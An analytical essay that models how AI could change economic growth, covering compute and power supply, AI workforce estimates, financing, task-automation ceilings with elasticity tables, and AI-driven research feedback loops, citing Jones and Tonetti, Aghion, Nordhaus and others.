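AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people who never slept. This projection depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency before then and on chips specialised for running models.

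### Why the counts disagree

The methods' estimates of compute per agent differ less than their totals suggest. Dividing the peak speed of Epoch AI's chips by the number of agents in the token table gives about 7 × 10^13 operations a second per agent for short inputs and 3 × 10^15 for long ones. Present models therefore use about as much compute per agent as the lowest estimate for the brain, and hundreds of times less than the highest. Nothing yet suggests that useful AI work needs 10^18 operations a second, though models that can do every job might need far more compute than present ones.

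The revenue count is lower than the token count because it includes only what customers buy, not everything the chips could produce. Many chips are used for training, research or other kinds of AI. The two calculations also assume different writing speeds, which accounts for a nearly threefold difference.

None of the methods measures finished work. An agent that runs for an hour may do a day's work or nothing useful. The essay *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* identifies the number of tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured. That number matters more here than the number of chips. If only hours counted, the 8 billion workers' worth of DeepSeek agents would more than triple the world's labour supply by about 2028. Li and Bye warn of a possible glut of agents if demand does not grow quickly enough.

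### Memory, buildings and power

To make an AI chip, manufacturers join processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, but the supply of processors did not. Memory was still the limit when Li and Bye made their estimate in October 2026. Agents make the shortage worse because they keep so much text in memory.

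Output can still jump when a better chip arrives. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65%, to 800,000, while their total computing power doubled. New designs can also run agents better than their rated speed suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw compute. If that growth continued, the potential AI workforce would double every five and a half months. But the gain comes partly from fixing the mismatch between fast processors and slow memory, which designers can do only once.

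Chips also need data centres to run in, and Josh You's estimate assumes that they start running about three months after they are sold. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

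Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI but may limit how much AI can run. OpenAI's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. In January 2026, Epoch AI likened the power capacity of all the world's AI chips to New York State's peak demand, about 30 gigawatts. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while its power use tripled, so each unit of compute needed about a quarter less power. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at that rate, AI's power demand will grow about 1.9-fold a year and pass 700 gigawatts by early 2031. That is a fifth of the world's current average electricity generation, which grows by only a few per cent a year.

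The bottom row of the brain table is implausible by the same arithmetic. At present efficiency, 3.5 billion AI workers at 10^15 operations a second would need about 460 gigawatts, an eighth of the world's electricity. At 10^18, they would need about 130 times the world's electricity. AI workers that needed that much compute could not match the human workforce within ten years unless chips became far more efficient.

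### Who pays for it

The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If spending grows by 30% a year and a dollar buys 35% more computation each year, the capacity added each year grows about 1.75-fold and doubles every 15 months. To keep up growth of 2.5-fold a year, which means doubling every nine months, spending would have to rise about 1.85-fold a year and would reach $9 trillion in 2030, nearly a third of all current world investment.

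A single fast-growing firm can keep raising money for some time. In an August case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier AI compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. But both companies rent most of their chips, so other firms carry much of the debt.

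By the third quarter, the cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash their businesses bring in, according to Epoch AI's data-centre research, so further growth depends on lenders. In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble at one firm could spread to others. A financial crisis could stop construction for years, though the chips already installed would remain.

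Lenders need customers to pay for the work. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute available through 2027 served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In that case, either prices would have to fall a long way or many chips would not be serving paying customers.

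AI already competes with other investment in the United States. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the computing and communications equipment in them at about 2.5% of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. A narrower measure in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier level. Furman finds that all other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1% over the same period as the boom. Spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year. The boom pushes up interest rates, which probably explains part of these declines. Furman also estimates that the building boom alone had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment.

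### Why compute can stay expensive while chips improve

Epoch AI estimates that the supply of tokens from a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand would grow about tenfold if prices stayed the same. The demand figure is uncertain because it mixes large and small models. If both figures are right, prices have to rise until demand matches supply. If each 1% rise in price reduces use by 1%, the price of a token from that model nearly triples in a year. If each 1% rise reduces use by 2%, the price rises 1.7-fold.

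Scarce compute mostly raises the price of the newest abilities, because customers can get older ones from smaller, cheaper models. Emberson and Roodman's latest measurements, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, show that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Buyers may pay far more for a chip than it costs to make, because its value to them depends on the work it can do. One large data centre in Epoch AI's records cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. Spread over five years, with 5% interest and electricity included, this comes to about $1.50 an hour. If each H100-equivalent could run two AI workers, each doing work that would cost $20 an hour from a person, firms would gain from renting it at any price up to $40 an hour. While chips are scarce, firms bid the rent towards that limit, so the cost ratio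 stays near 1 for the least valuable work that AI does, even though the chip itself is cheap.

High rents also pay for new factories. How long the scarcity lasts depends on how fast memory makers, chip plants and power companies can expand. If they overbuild, rents can fall below the cost of the chips, as the reports of unsold servers in late 2026 suggest.

### Growth by reinvestment

An economy whose machines can do all the work can grow by using part of its output to build more machines. If output per dollar of capital stays constant, the growth rate is

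g = s × Y/K − δ

where Y/K is yearly output per dollar of capital, s is the share of output reinvested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, people reinvest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out, growth is 3.3% and output doubles in 21 years.

With AI workers, growth of this kind no longer depends on finding people to run the new machines, but the AI workers need capital too. In a made-up example, an AI worker with a robot body produces $60,000 of output a year. It needs a $50,000 robot, $100,000 worth of buildings and tools, and $25,000 worth of chips (half an H100-equivalent, to run at 10^15 operations a second). Owners reinvest half of all output. A tenth of the equipment wears out each year if it runs one shift a day, and a fifth if it runs three shifts and produces three times as much.

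| Compute for each worker | Growth, one shift | Doubling time | Growth, three shifts | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10% | 7.3 years | 40% | 2.1 years |
| $25,000 (10^15) | 7.1% | 10 years | 31% | 2.5 years |
| $250,000 (10^16) | −2.5% | never | 2.5% | 28 years |

At $25,000, compute is a small part of the equipment cost, and making it free would shorten the doubling time by only a few months in the three-shift case, because buildings, tools and robots would still limit growth. At $250,000, compute is most of the cost, and machines that run for a single shift don't produce enough to replace themselves. Running the equipment around the clock helps as much as any fall in chip prices, and machines can work those hours more easily than people.

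The reinvestment loop also works within the AI industry. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include a loop in which higher output finances more compute and data, which can relieve bottlenecks in AI progress. They also warn that growth in compute may run into limits on power, capital or the growth of the wider economy. The industry now gets most of its capital from outside, so it can grow much faster than the economy, but only until it accounts for a large share of all investment.

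### Factories that build factories

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, and that the resulting speed-up in research would probably lead to explosive industrial expansion. Physical expansion can't keep up with growth in cognitive labour, because much of that growth comes from better software, whereas robots have to be built from metal in factories.

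In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) estimate that AI directing human workers could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories and robots, built with roughly present technology, could then copy themselves about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines that nobody has yet built might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

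If industry can copy itself in one year, the economy takes longer than a year to double when people consume some of the output. Suppose a dollar of automated industry produces $1.20 a year and a fifth of the industry wears out each year. If all the output goes into new factories, industry doubles in a year. If people consume half of it, industry grows 40% a year and doubles in 2.1 years.

Construction delays slow growth, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, and the effect is larger here because growth is faster. If each new plant takes a year to build, the industry that would otherwise double every year takes about 1.7 years to double. If each plant takes two years, the doubling time rises to 2.4 years. Automated builders might shorten the delay, but setting concrete and issuing permits would still take time.

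A system that can copy itself also has to include a very large part of the economy. A robot factory needs motors, chips, steel and power, so it can reproduce only together with the plants and mines that supply them. The part that expands most slowly limits the rest, as memory now limits the supply of AI chips. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and the richest ores run out first. Recycling and substitute materials can help, but developing them takes investment that could otherwise go into more robots.

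Energy and land set a more distant limit. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Solar panels that covered a tenth of the world's land and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply roughly 540 terawatts. If each unit of output keeps needing the same energy, world output could grow more than 20-fold, which is just under five doublings. Five doublings would take more than a century at today's growth of about 3% a year, but only ten years if output doubled every two years. Greater efficiency, nuclear power, energy from space or a shift towards output that needs little energy could extend the limit. Without these changes, energy and land could support about a decade of explosive growth, but not several decades.

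## How tasks left to people limit output

Energy and land eventually limit an economy whose machines can do everything. If machines can do only part of the work, the number of people available to do the rest limits output much sooner.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

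Suppose households spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Machines then cut the price of goods by a factor of 100. Households buy more goods, but far less than 100 times as much, so the share of spending on goods falls from 50% to 9%. Total output rises 3.3-fold, partly because factory workers move into care. A second hundredfold fall in the price of goods adds only 19%, because goods are by then a small share of spending.

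With an elasticity above 1, spending would move towards the cheap goods instead, and growth would speed up. Computers give some evidence that the elasticity is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became vastly more plentiful over the same decades, but its price fell faster than its use grew.

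### The ceiling on output

Think of the economy's work as a long list of equally important tasks. If x is the amount done of each task and e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is

Y = (average of x^((e − 1)/e))^(e/(e − 1))

At the start, people do everything, and each x and Y equal 1. AI then does a share s of the tasks for free and without limit. When e is below 1, the exponent (e − 1)/e is negative, so a task done in unlimited amounts adds zero to the average. It stops holding output back, but it can do no more than that. The workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. Output becomes

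Y = (1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))

The first factor is the gain from AI doing some tasks without limit, and the second is the gain from putting more people on the rest. If AI does half the tasks and e is 0.5, each factor is 2, so output rises fourfold.

| Share of tasks AI does | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
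| 50% | 2.4 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 18 times | 27 times | 100 times | 2,200 times |
| 99% | 316 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 4.6 million times |

If AI costs a fraction c of what a worker costs, output is multiplied by (1 − s + s × c^(1 − e))^(−1/(1 − e)). With 30% of tasks automated (s = 0.3), an elasticity of 0.5 (e = 0.5) and AI at a tenth of the human cost, output rises to about 1.6 times its original level. The same AI doubles output in the Cobb–Douglas case, where the elasticity is 1. With the elasticity at 0.5, cutting the cost to a hundredth raises the multiple to 1.9, close to the limit of about 2 that free AI would reach.

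The gain in output from automating cognitive work depends on what the displaced workers do next. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines could do unlimited cognitive work, American output would rise by only 18%. They count cognitive work as half of labour income, or a third of GDP, and use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Their formula assumes that the former office workers add nothing to the rest of the economy. If those workers doubled the labour available for physical work, the same assumptions would give a rise of 48%. If investors then doubled the stock of machines and buildings too, output would reach 2.4 times its starting level. Retraining and construction take years, so 18% is a better estimate of the initial effect than of the eventual one.

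Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure, 19%, from an essay by Charles Jones that counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs. The same formula gives 19% when the elasticity is 0.2.

### Fast growth below a ceiling

As with any level effect, growth on the way to a ceiling depends on how long the rise takes. The table shows growth if output rises evenly to each ceiling over 5, 10 or 30 years, assuming an elasticity of 0.5, with doubling times in brackets. Growth from any other source would be additional.

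| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling | Reached in 5 years | Reached in 10 years | Reached in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 15% a year (4.9 years) | 7.4% (9.7 years) | 2.4% (29 years) |
| 50% | 4 times | 32% (2.5 years) | 15% (5 years) | 4.7% (15 years) |
| 90% | 100 times | 151% (9 months) | 58% (1.5 years) | 17% (4.5 years) |

Growth would exceed 30% a year if AI took over half of all tasks within about five years, or 90% of them within about seventeen years. Tasks left to people therefore prevent explosive growth only if they make up a large share of work or if automation is slow.

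### A ceiling that rises every year

Machines have been taking over work for two centuries, yet growth in the richest countries has been steady. An early model by Joseph Zeira, which Aghion and colleagues take as their starting point, implies that growth should have risen. It uses the Cobb–Douglas form, in which output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the rate at which technology improves and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If g is 1% and machines go from doing a third of tasks to half, growth should rise from 1.5% to 2%, but American growth shows no such rise.

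Aghion and colleagues get steady growth by setting the elasticity below 1 and letting machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In their simulation, output grows by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years. Machines eventually do nearly every task but account for only about a third of all income, because their products become so cheap that most spending still goes to the work people do.

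The ceiling formula explains why growth is steady. Whenever the share of work left to people halves, the ceiling rises by the same factor. This gives a simple rule:

doubling time of output = (1 − e) × halving time of the human share of tasks

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and the share of tasks left to people halves every 70 years, output grows by 2% a year. For output to grow by 30% a year, that share would have to halve every 5.3 years, or every 3.8 years if the elasticity were 0.3.

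The rule assumes that machines are plentiful in the tasks they already do. If automation outpaces investment, machines become the scarce input, and growth depends on how quickly people can build more of them. If machines take over every task, the limit on output disappears. Output then grows through reinvestment, and Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate keeps rising as the machines improve.

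### Weak links in American data

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". In their model, as in Restrepo's, firms automate a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person, so the switch adds nothing to output. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving at a task where people improve little.

To measure how far automation has gone, they had ChatGPT's research tool list tasks that American industries have needed since 1950 and estimate what share of each task was done by machines in each decade. By these estimates, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023. With their elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling formula gives a resulting sixfold rise in output per worker, or 2.5% a year. The effective labour each worker supplies, which is what they need to explain, grew by 2.3% a year, so automation accounts for all of that growth.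 An elasticity of 0.5 would have given a twelvefold rise, which would fit the data only if people, or technology in general, had been getting worse by 0.9% a year.

They also estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have been lost. This is because improving machines at tasks they already do soon adds little to output.

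The argument that automation is the main source of growth depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate. In the main case, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, this minimum drops to 0.1 points and the argument becomes much weaker.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model in two ways:

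| | Machines improve as in the whole economy | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% (doubles in 35 years) | 4.2% (17 years) |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 (28 years) | over 6% in 2030 (under 12 years), nearly 10% in 2040 (about 7.5 years) |
| Outcome by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite income, unless some essential tasks always need people |

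These figures are for the United States. The second column starts at twice the country's historical growth rate, so its dates are better read as the number of years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. In newer simulations from Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), presented in May, growth in the fast case reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that growth rate to 2040. Output would then double in under six years, which is still well short of explosive growth.

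### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which doubles output in under four years. In his model it arrives if information capital (computers, software and the like) can easily replace other inputs. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital takes over more and more of production.

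Nordhaus first checked consumers' spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed growth by only about 0.1 points a year. He then ran six tests on production in the United States:

- The elasticity between capital and labour was close to 1, too close to tell which side it fell on.
- Productivity growth was not rising. It had peaked in the 1950s.
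- Capital's share of income was rising, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000.
- The ratio of capital to output was not rising.
- Information capital was a growing part of all capital, but slowly.
- Hidden progress in computing was not showing up as faster productivity growth in other industries.

Only the tests on capital's share and on information capital favoured a singularity, and extending their trends put it about a century or more away. Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in 2021.

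Data in Jones and Tonetti show that capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches about 80%, which at the recent pace would happen around 2120. However, the share of income paid to computers has fallen, which is some evidence against such an acceleration.

Neither set of figures covers the AI systems of the last few years, and extrapolating a straight line is a poor way to estimate when an acceleration will happen. Nordhaus also noted that the past might mislead, because going from two pilots to one doubles the productivity of each pilot, while going from one to none removes the need for pilots. His tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do most jobs.

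### What is the elasticity?

No one can observe the elasticity between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of substitution between capital and labour. They cite a review that puts the figure at about 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates include two ways a firm can respond to higher wages, which are buying more of the goods and services that use little labour and handing more tasks to machines. The elasticity between tasks covers only the first. Nordhaus reads the earlier literature as supporting a figure of about 1, which is hard to reconcile with their reading. If he is right, the upper limit on the elasticity between tasks is much higher.

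I find values of 0.5 or below more plausible for the economy so far, mainly because decades of falling computing prices did not raise computers' share of income for long. But the estimates come from modest changes in wages and prices. The data include nothing like a hundredfold fall in the cost of thinking, which might lead people to reorganise production in ways they never had reason to try. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that automating a task with AI has a fixed cost, such as training a model, so how easily AI replaces labour depends on the scale of the task. There may therefore be no single value for the whole economy.

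Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions several other parts of the Jones and Tonetti model. In the model, new ideas add to a single stock of knowledge that improves machines at all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The cost disease strengthens their incentive to do so. In the household example, care ends up as 91% of spending, so anyone who could automate part of it would have a very large market.

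Coey also notes that AI may help people with the remaining tasks without replacing them. If AI tools let a nurse look after twice as many patients equally well, and did the same for everyone else in the remaining jobs, the ceiling would double whatever the elasticity. The model also does not separate digital workers, which investors can add quickly, from other capital. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and does not estimate how much any of these points would matter.

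Bayesian Investor raises a different objection, that the elasticity limits growth to the pace of human labour only until robots can do the remaining work. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, in which growth explodes once the last weak links are automated. The disagreement is about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, and interprets Jones and Tonetti's slower case as implying that such robots will arrive in the 2040s or later.

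### Results that depend on exact assumptions

Some of these models give steady growth or a steady share for capital only if two rates match exactly. In Aghion and colleagues' model, when machines improve at old tasks while also taking over new ones, capital's share stays constant only if automation slows at just the right pace, which they acknowledge is a knife-edge condition. They also offer a rougher account, in which thirty-year bursts of automation alternate with thirty-year pauses. The resulting pattern looks a little like American history, but one could choose bursts and pauses to fit almost any history.

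Jones and Tonetti partly solve this problem. In their model, capital's share settles near 36% without fine-tuning the pace of automation if the last few tasks get steadily harder to automate. Their long-run results depend on a different exact assumption, that machines eventually take over each task but at any given time some tasks are still left to people. Growth explodes if machines take over all tasks, but if people keep 3% of tasks forever, it eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

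Another long-run estimate, from Jones and Tonetti, is just as uncertain because it depends heavily on Φ, their measure of the strength of the research loop. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth of income per person is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, which they set at 1%. In their cautious case Φ is 0.95, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, which doubles output in four years. If Φ were 0.90, growth would reach 9%, and if it were above 1, growth would have no limit. Their data are not precise enough to distinguish between these values.

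The reply is that the three assumptions about the last tasks produce indistinguishable growth for 75 years in the cautious case. This is a fair defence of the forecasts for the next few decades if automation continues at roughly its historical pace, but in the fast case the growth paths separate before 2060.

In theory, leaving even 1% of tasks to people limits output, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the limit is 10,000 times the original output, far beyond the point at which energy or materials would run short. Over the next few decades, whether people keep a few per cent of tasks or a third of them matters more than whether they keep any at all.

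### Which tasks will people keep?

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades. Their examples include calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at any of these jobs that the economy needs to grow.

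For physical work, the evidence is thin on both sides. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's time horizons and on the hope that progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. Those horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so they are weak evidence about jobs like repairing old wiring. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 robot race held by DARPA, the American defence agency. The comparison may be harsh because driving mistakes can kill, though mistakes in electrical work and nursing can too.

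Customers may want a person to serve them even when a machine does the job well. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy needs more of it as it expands, and supplementary if it does not. The preference for people limits growth only in the first case. Care for the old and sick may be a bottleneck, because people spend more on it as they grow richer.

Legal requirements can also be bottlenecks. If the law requires a human engineer to approve every new building, construction can't grow faster than the number of buildings engineers can approve. A rule that requires a human head of state wouldn't limit growth, because a country needs only one however large its economy becomes. Legislatures can change the approval rule, and would face more pressure to do so as approvals became expensive.

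A task that people keep only because AI is too expensive limits output less than one that AI can't do at all. As output nears the ceiling, nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining work, so their wages rise about as much as output. With half of all tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, wages rise towards four times their starting level. A machine that costs three times today's wage then becomes worth using, and output can rise past the ceiling, but one that costs ten times today's wage isn't worth using until it gets cheaper or wages rise for some other reason.

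## How research done by AI changes the pace

Research can make AI less expensive by reducing the computation needed to run it, and can find ways to automate some of the tasks that people still do. If AI can do part of this research, it can become affordable sooner and take on a wider range of work.

### Ideas, people and increasing returns

A second oven helps only the bakery that owns it, but every bakery in the world can use a better recipe at once. A country with twice as many workers and machines can copy every factory it has and produce twice as much. If it also has better ideas to use in them, its output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

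Davidson argues that increasing returns drove the old feedback loop between output, population and ideas. He cites economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that had little contact with each other. The regions rank in the same order by population in 10,000 BCE as by technology in 1500. But the sample is small, and Eurasia probably also had better plants and animals for farming than Australia.

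After falling birth rates broke that loop, income per person kept growing steadily, but the number of researchers had to grow exponentially to sustain that growth. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth in income. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, so he expects income growth to slow too unless AIs doing research restore the loop.

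### When growth speeds itself up

Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation of this form:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that the same researchers produce.

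Technology can grow steadily only if research effort grows too. Each 1% growth in research effort supports r% growth in technology, where r = λ/β. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of r = 0.32 for the American economy, so research effort has to grow about 3% a year for technology to grow 1% a year. If research effort stopped growing and λ were 1, technology's annual growth rate would fall from 1% to 0.5% in 32 years.

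Now suppose that AI can do research and other work, so that people can spend output on more researchers and workers as well as more machines. Let b be the combined weight in production of everything that output can buy. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if

r + b > 1

If everything that output can buy doubles, including research, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^r and output by a factor of 2^(r + b). If output more than doubles, each round of investment pays for a larger one. The table uses an r of 0.32. It gives labour a weight of 0.7 and machines a weight of 0.3, except in the row with land.

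| What extra output can buy | Output once those inputs have doubled |
|---|---|
| Machines | 1.2 times |
| Machines and AI researchers | 1.5 times |
| Machines, AI researchers and AI workers, with a weight of 0.23 on land | 2.1 times |
| Machines, AI researchers and AI workers, with no fixed inputs | 2.5 times |

If AI does all the research but people still do all the other work, growth doesn't accelerate. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research would speed up the economic transformation but might not produce it alone. The weight on land comes from Hanson's main case, where growth settles at a steady rate because technology and computer prices improve at fixed rates. If research effort grew with output, the growth rate would keep rising.

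### Objections to such fast growth

World growth has risen about tenfold before, from 0.3% a year to 3%, and Davidson takes this as a reason not to rule out another tenfold rise, to 30%. This argument depends heavily on ancient growth rates, which are very uncertain. If growth started at 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would be a reason not to rule out 300%. Measured in percentage points, growth has risen by only about three. But someone in 1600 who expected no increase larger than those already seen would have ruled out the growth of the twentieth century.

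If output per person grew 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years. Many of those gains would not require new inventions. Some people already consume about $1 million worth of goods and services a year, roughly 100 times average world output per person, and raising everyone to that level would take about 18 years at 30% growth. However, many poor countries make little use of existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and cheap AI labour wouldn't necessarily solve those problems.

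Other gains do need inventions. Self-driving cars save drivers' time, but doubling their number doesn't get anyone across town sooner. That would require a faster way to travel, and inventing one takes experiments as well as thought. An AI with a new theory of physics might have to wait years for a particle accelerator that could test it.

Davidson thinks it more likely that growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell than because ideas became much harder to find, though he considers the second explanation possible. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century if population had kept growing with output, even with the measured difficulty of finding ideas.

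He thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that AI able to do every job would lead to explosive growth, and more than a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. For the second figure, he assumes only a little over a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, which looks low after the progress since 2021. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation and explosive growth this century are about as likely as not.

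### Why research can justify a high price

An AI that replaces a bookkeeper for an hour saves one hour's pay, but a research result can save money every time somebody uses it. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). A 1% saving is worth $100 million a year to a developer that spends $10 billion a year on training. If engineers could have found the same improvements for $1 million, an AI with a cost ratio of 10 would cost $10 million and still pay for itself in about five weeks.

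If the developer could hire the engineers, it would rather pay them a tenth as much. Paying a high price for AI research therefore makes sense only when good researchers are scarce or when a result is worth much more now than later. Both conditions apply in AI development, where a leading model loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks. Competition also limits what a developer will pay, since rivals soon copy its ideas.

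While AI is scarce and expensive, AI research is one of the first uses that is worth the expense. The first research tasks given to AI will probably be those whose results are cheap to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run than with designing new architectures, which are expensive to test. Some of these gains are limited. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed. Progress may therefore come in spurts that fade once the easy improvements run out.

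Customers outside the AI industry also benefit from this research, because it makes AI affordable sooner. A cost ratio of 100 that falls threefold a year takes 4.2 years to reach 1. If AI doubled the pace of research progress, so that the ratio fell ninefold a year, it would take 2.1 years.

### Capability and efficiency

A larger AI workforce can build better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop and warns that a shortage of training data or of compute for experiments could slow it. The loop is strongest if it can keep speeding up progress without more chips or human researchers.

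Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI's capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research work that a unit of compute produces on those tasks, so doubling it halves the running cost at a given price of compute. Better work on a task that AI can already do also counts as efficiency. Many earlier models combine the two into one number, which implies that enough first-year students could outdo any brilliant researcher.

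Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of either 100 or 10,000 more. The table shows its total research output, measured in researchers and calculated with Tadepalli's formula and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61.

| Supply of AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers' worth | 200 | 200 | 200 |
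| 10,000 researchers' worth | 546 | 6,800 | 10,100 |

Research output rises a lot only if both the capability and the efficiency of AI improve. When AI labour is scarce, being able to do more tasks adds nothing, because the laboratory only spreads the same labour more thinly. When AI labour is plentiful but can do only half the tasks, the human researchers doing the other half limit output, as in the ceiling formula for the whole economy.

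For progress to keep accelerating, both have to improve fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and cuts the share of research tasks left to people by μ%. With σ as the elasticity between tasks, the two conditions are

efficiency return = λη / β > 1

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The capability return is the number of times the limit on research output set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. If either return is below 1, each round of progress makes possible less research than the next round requires, and progress eventually slows.

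### Why running cost is the likelier limit

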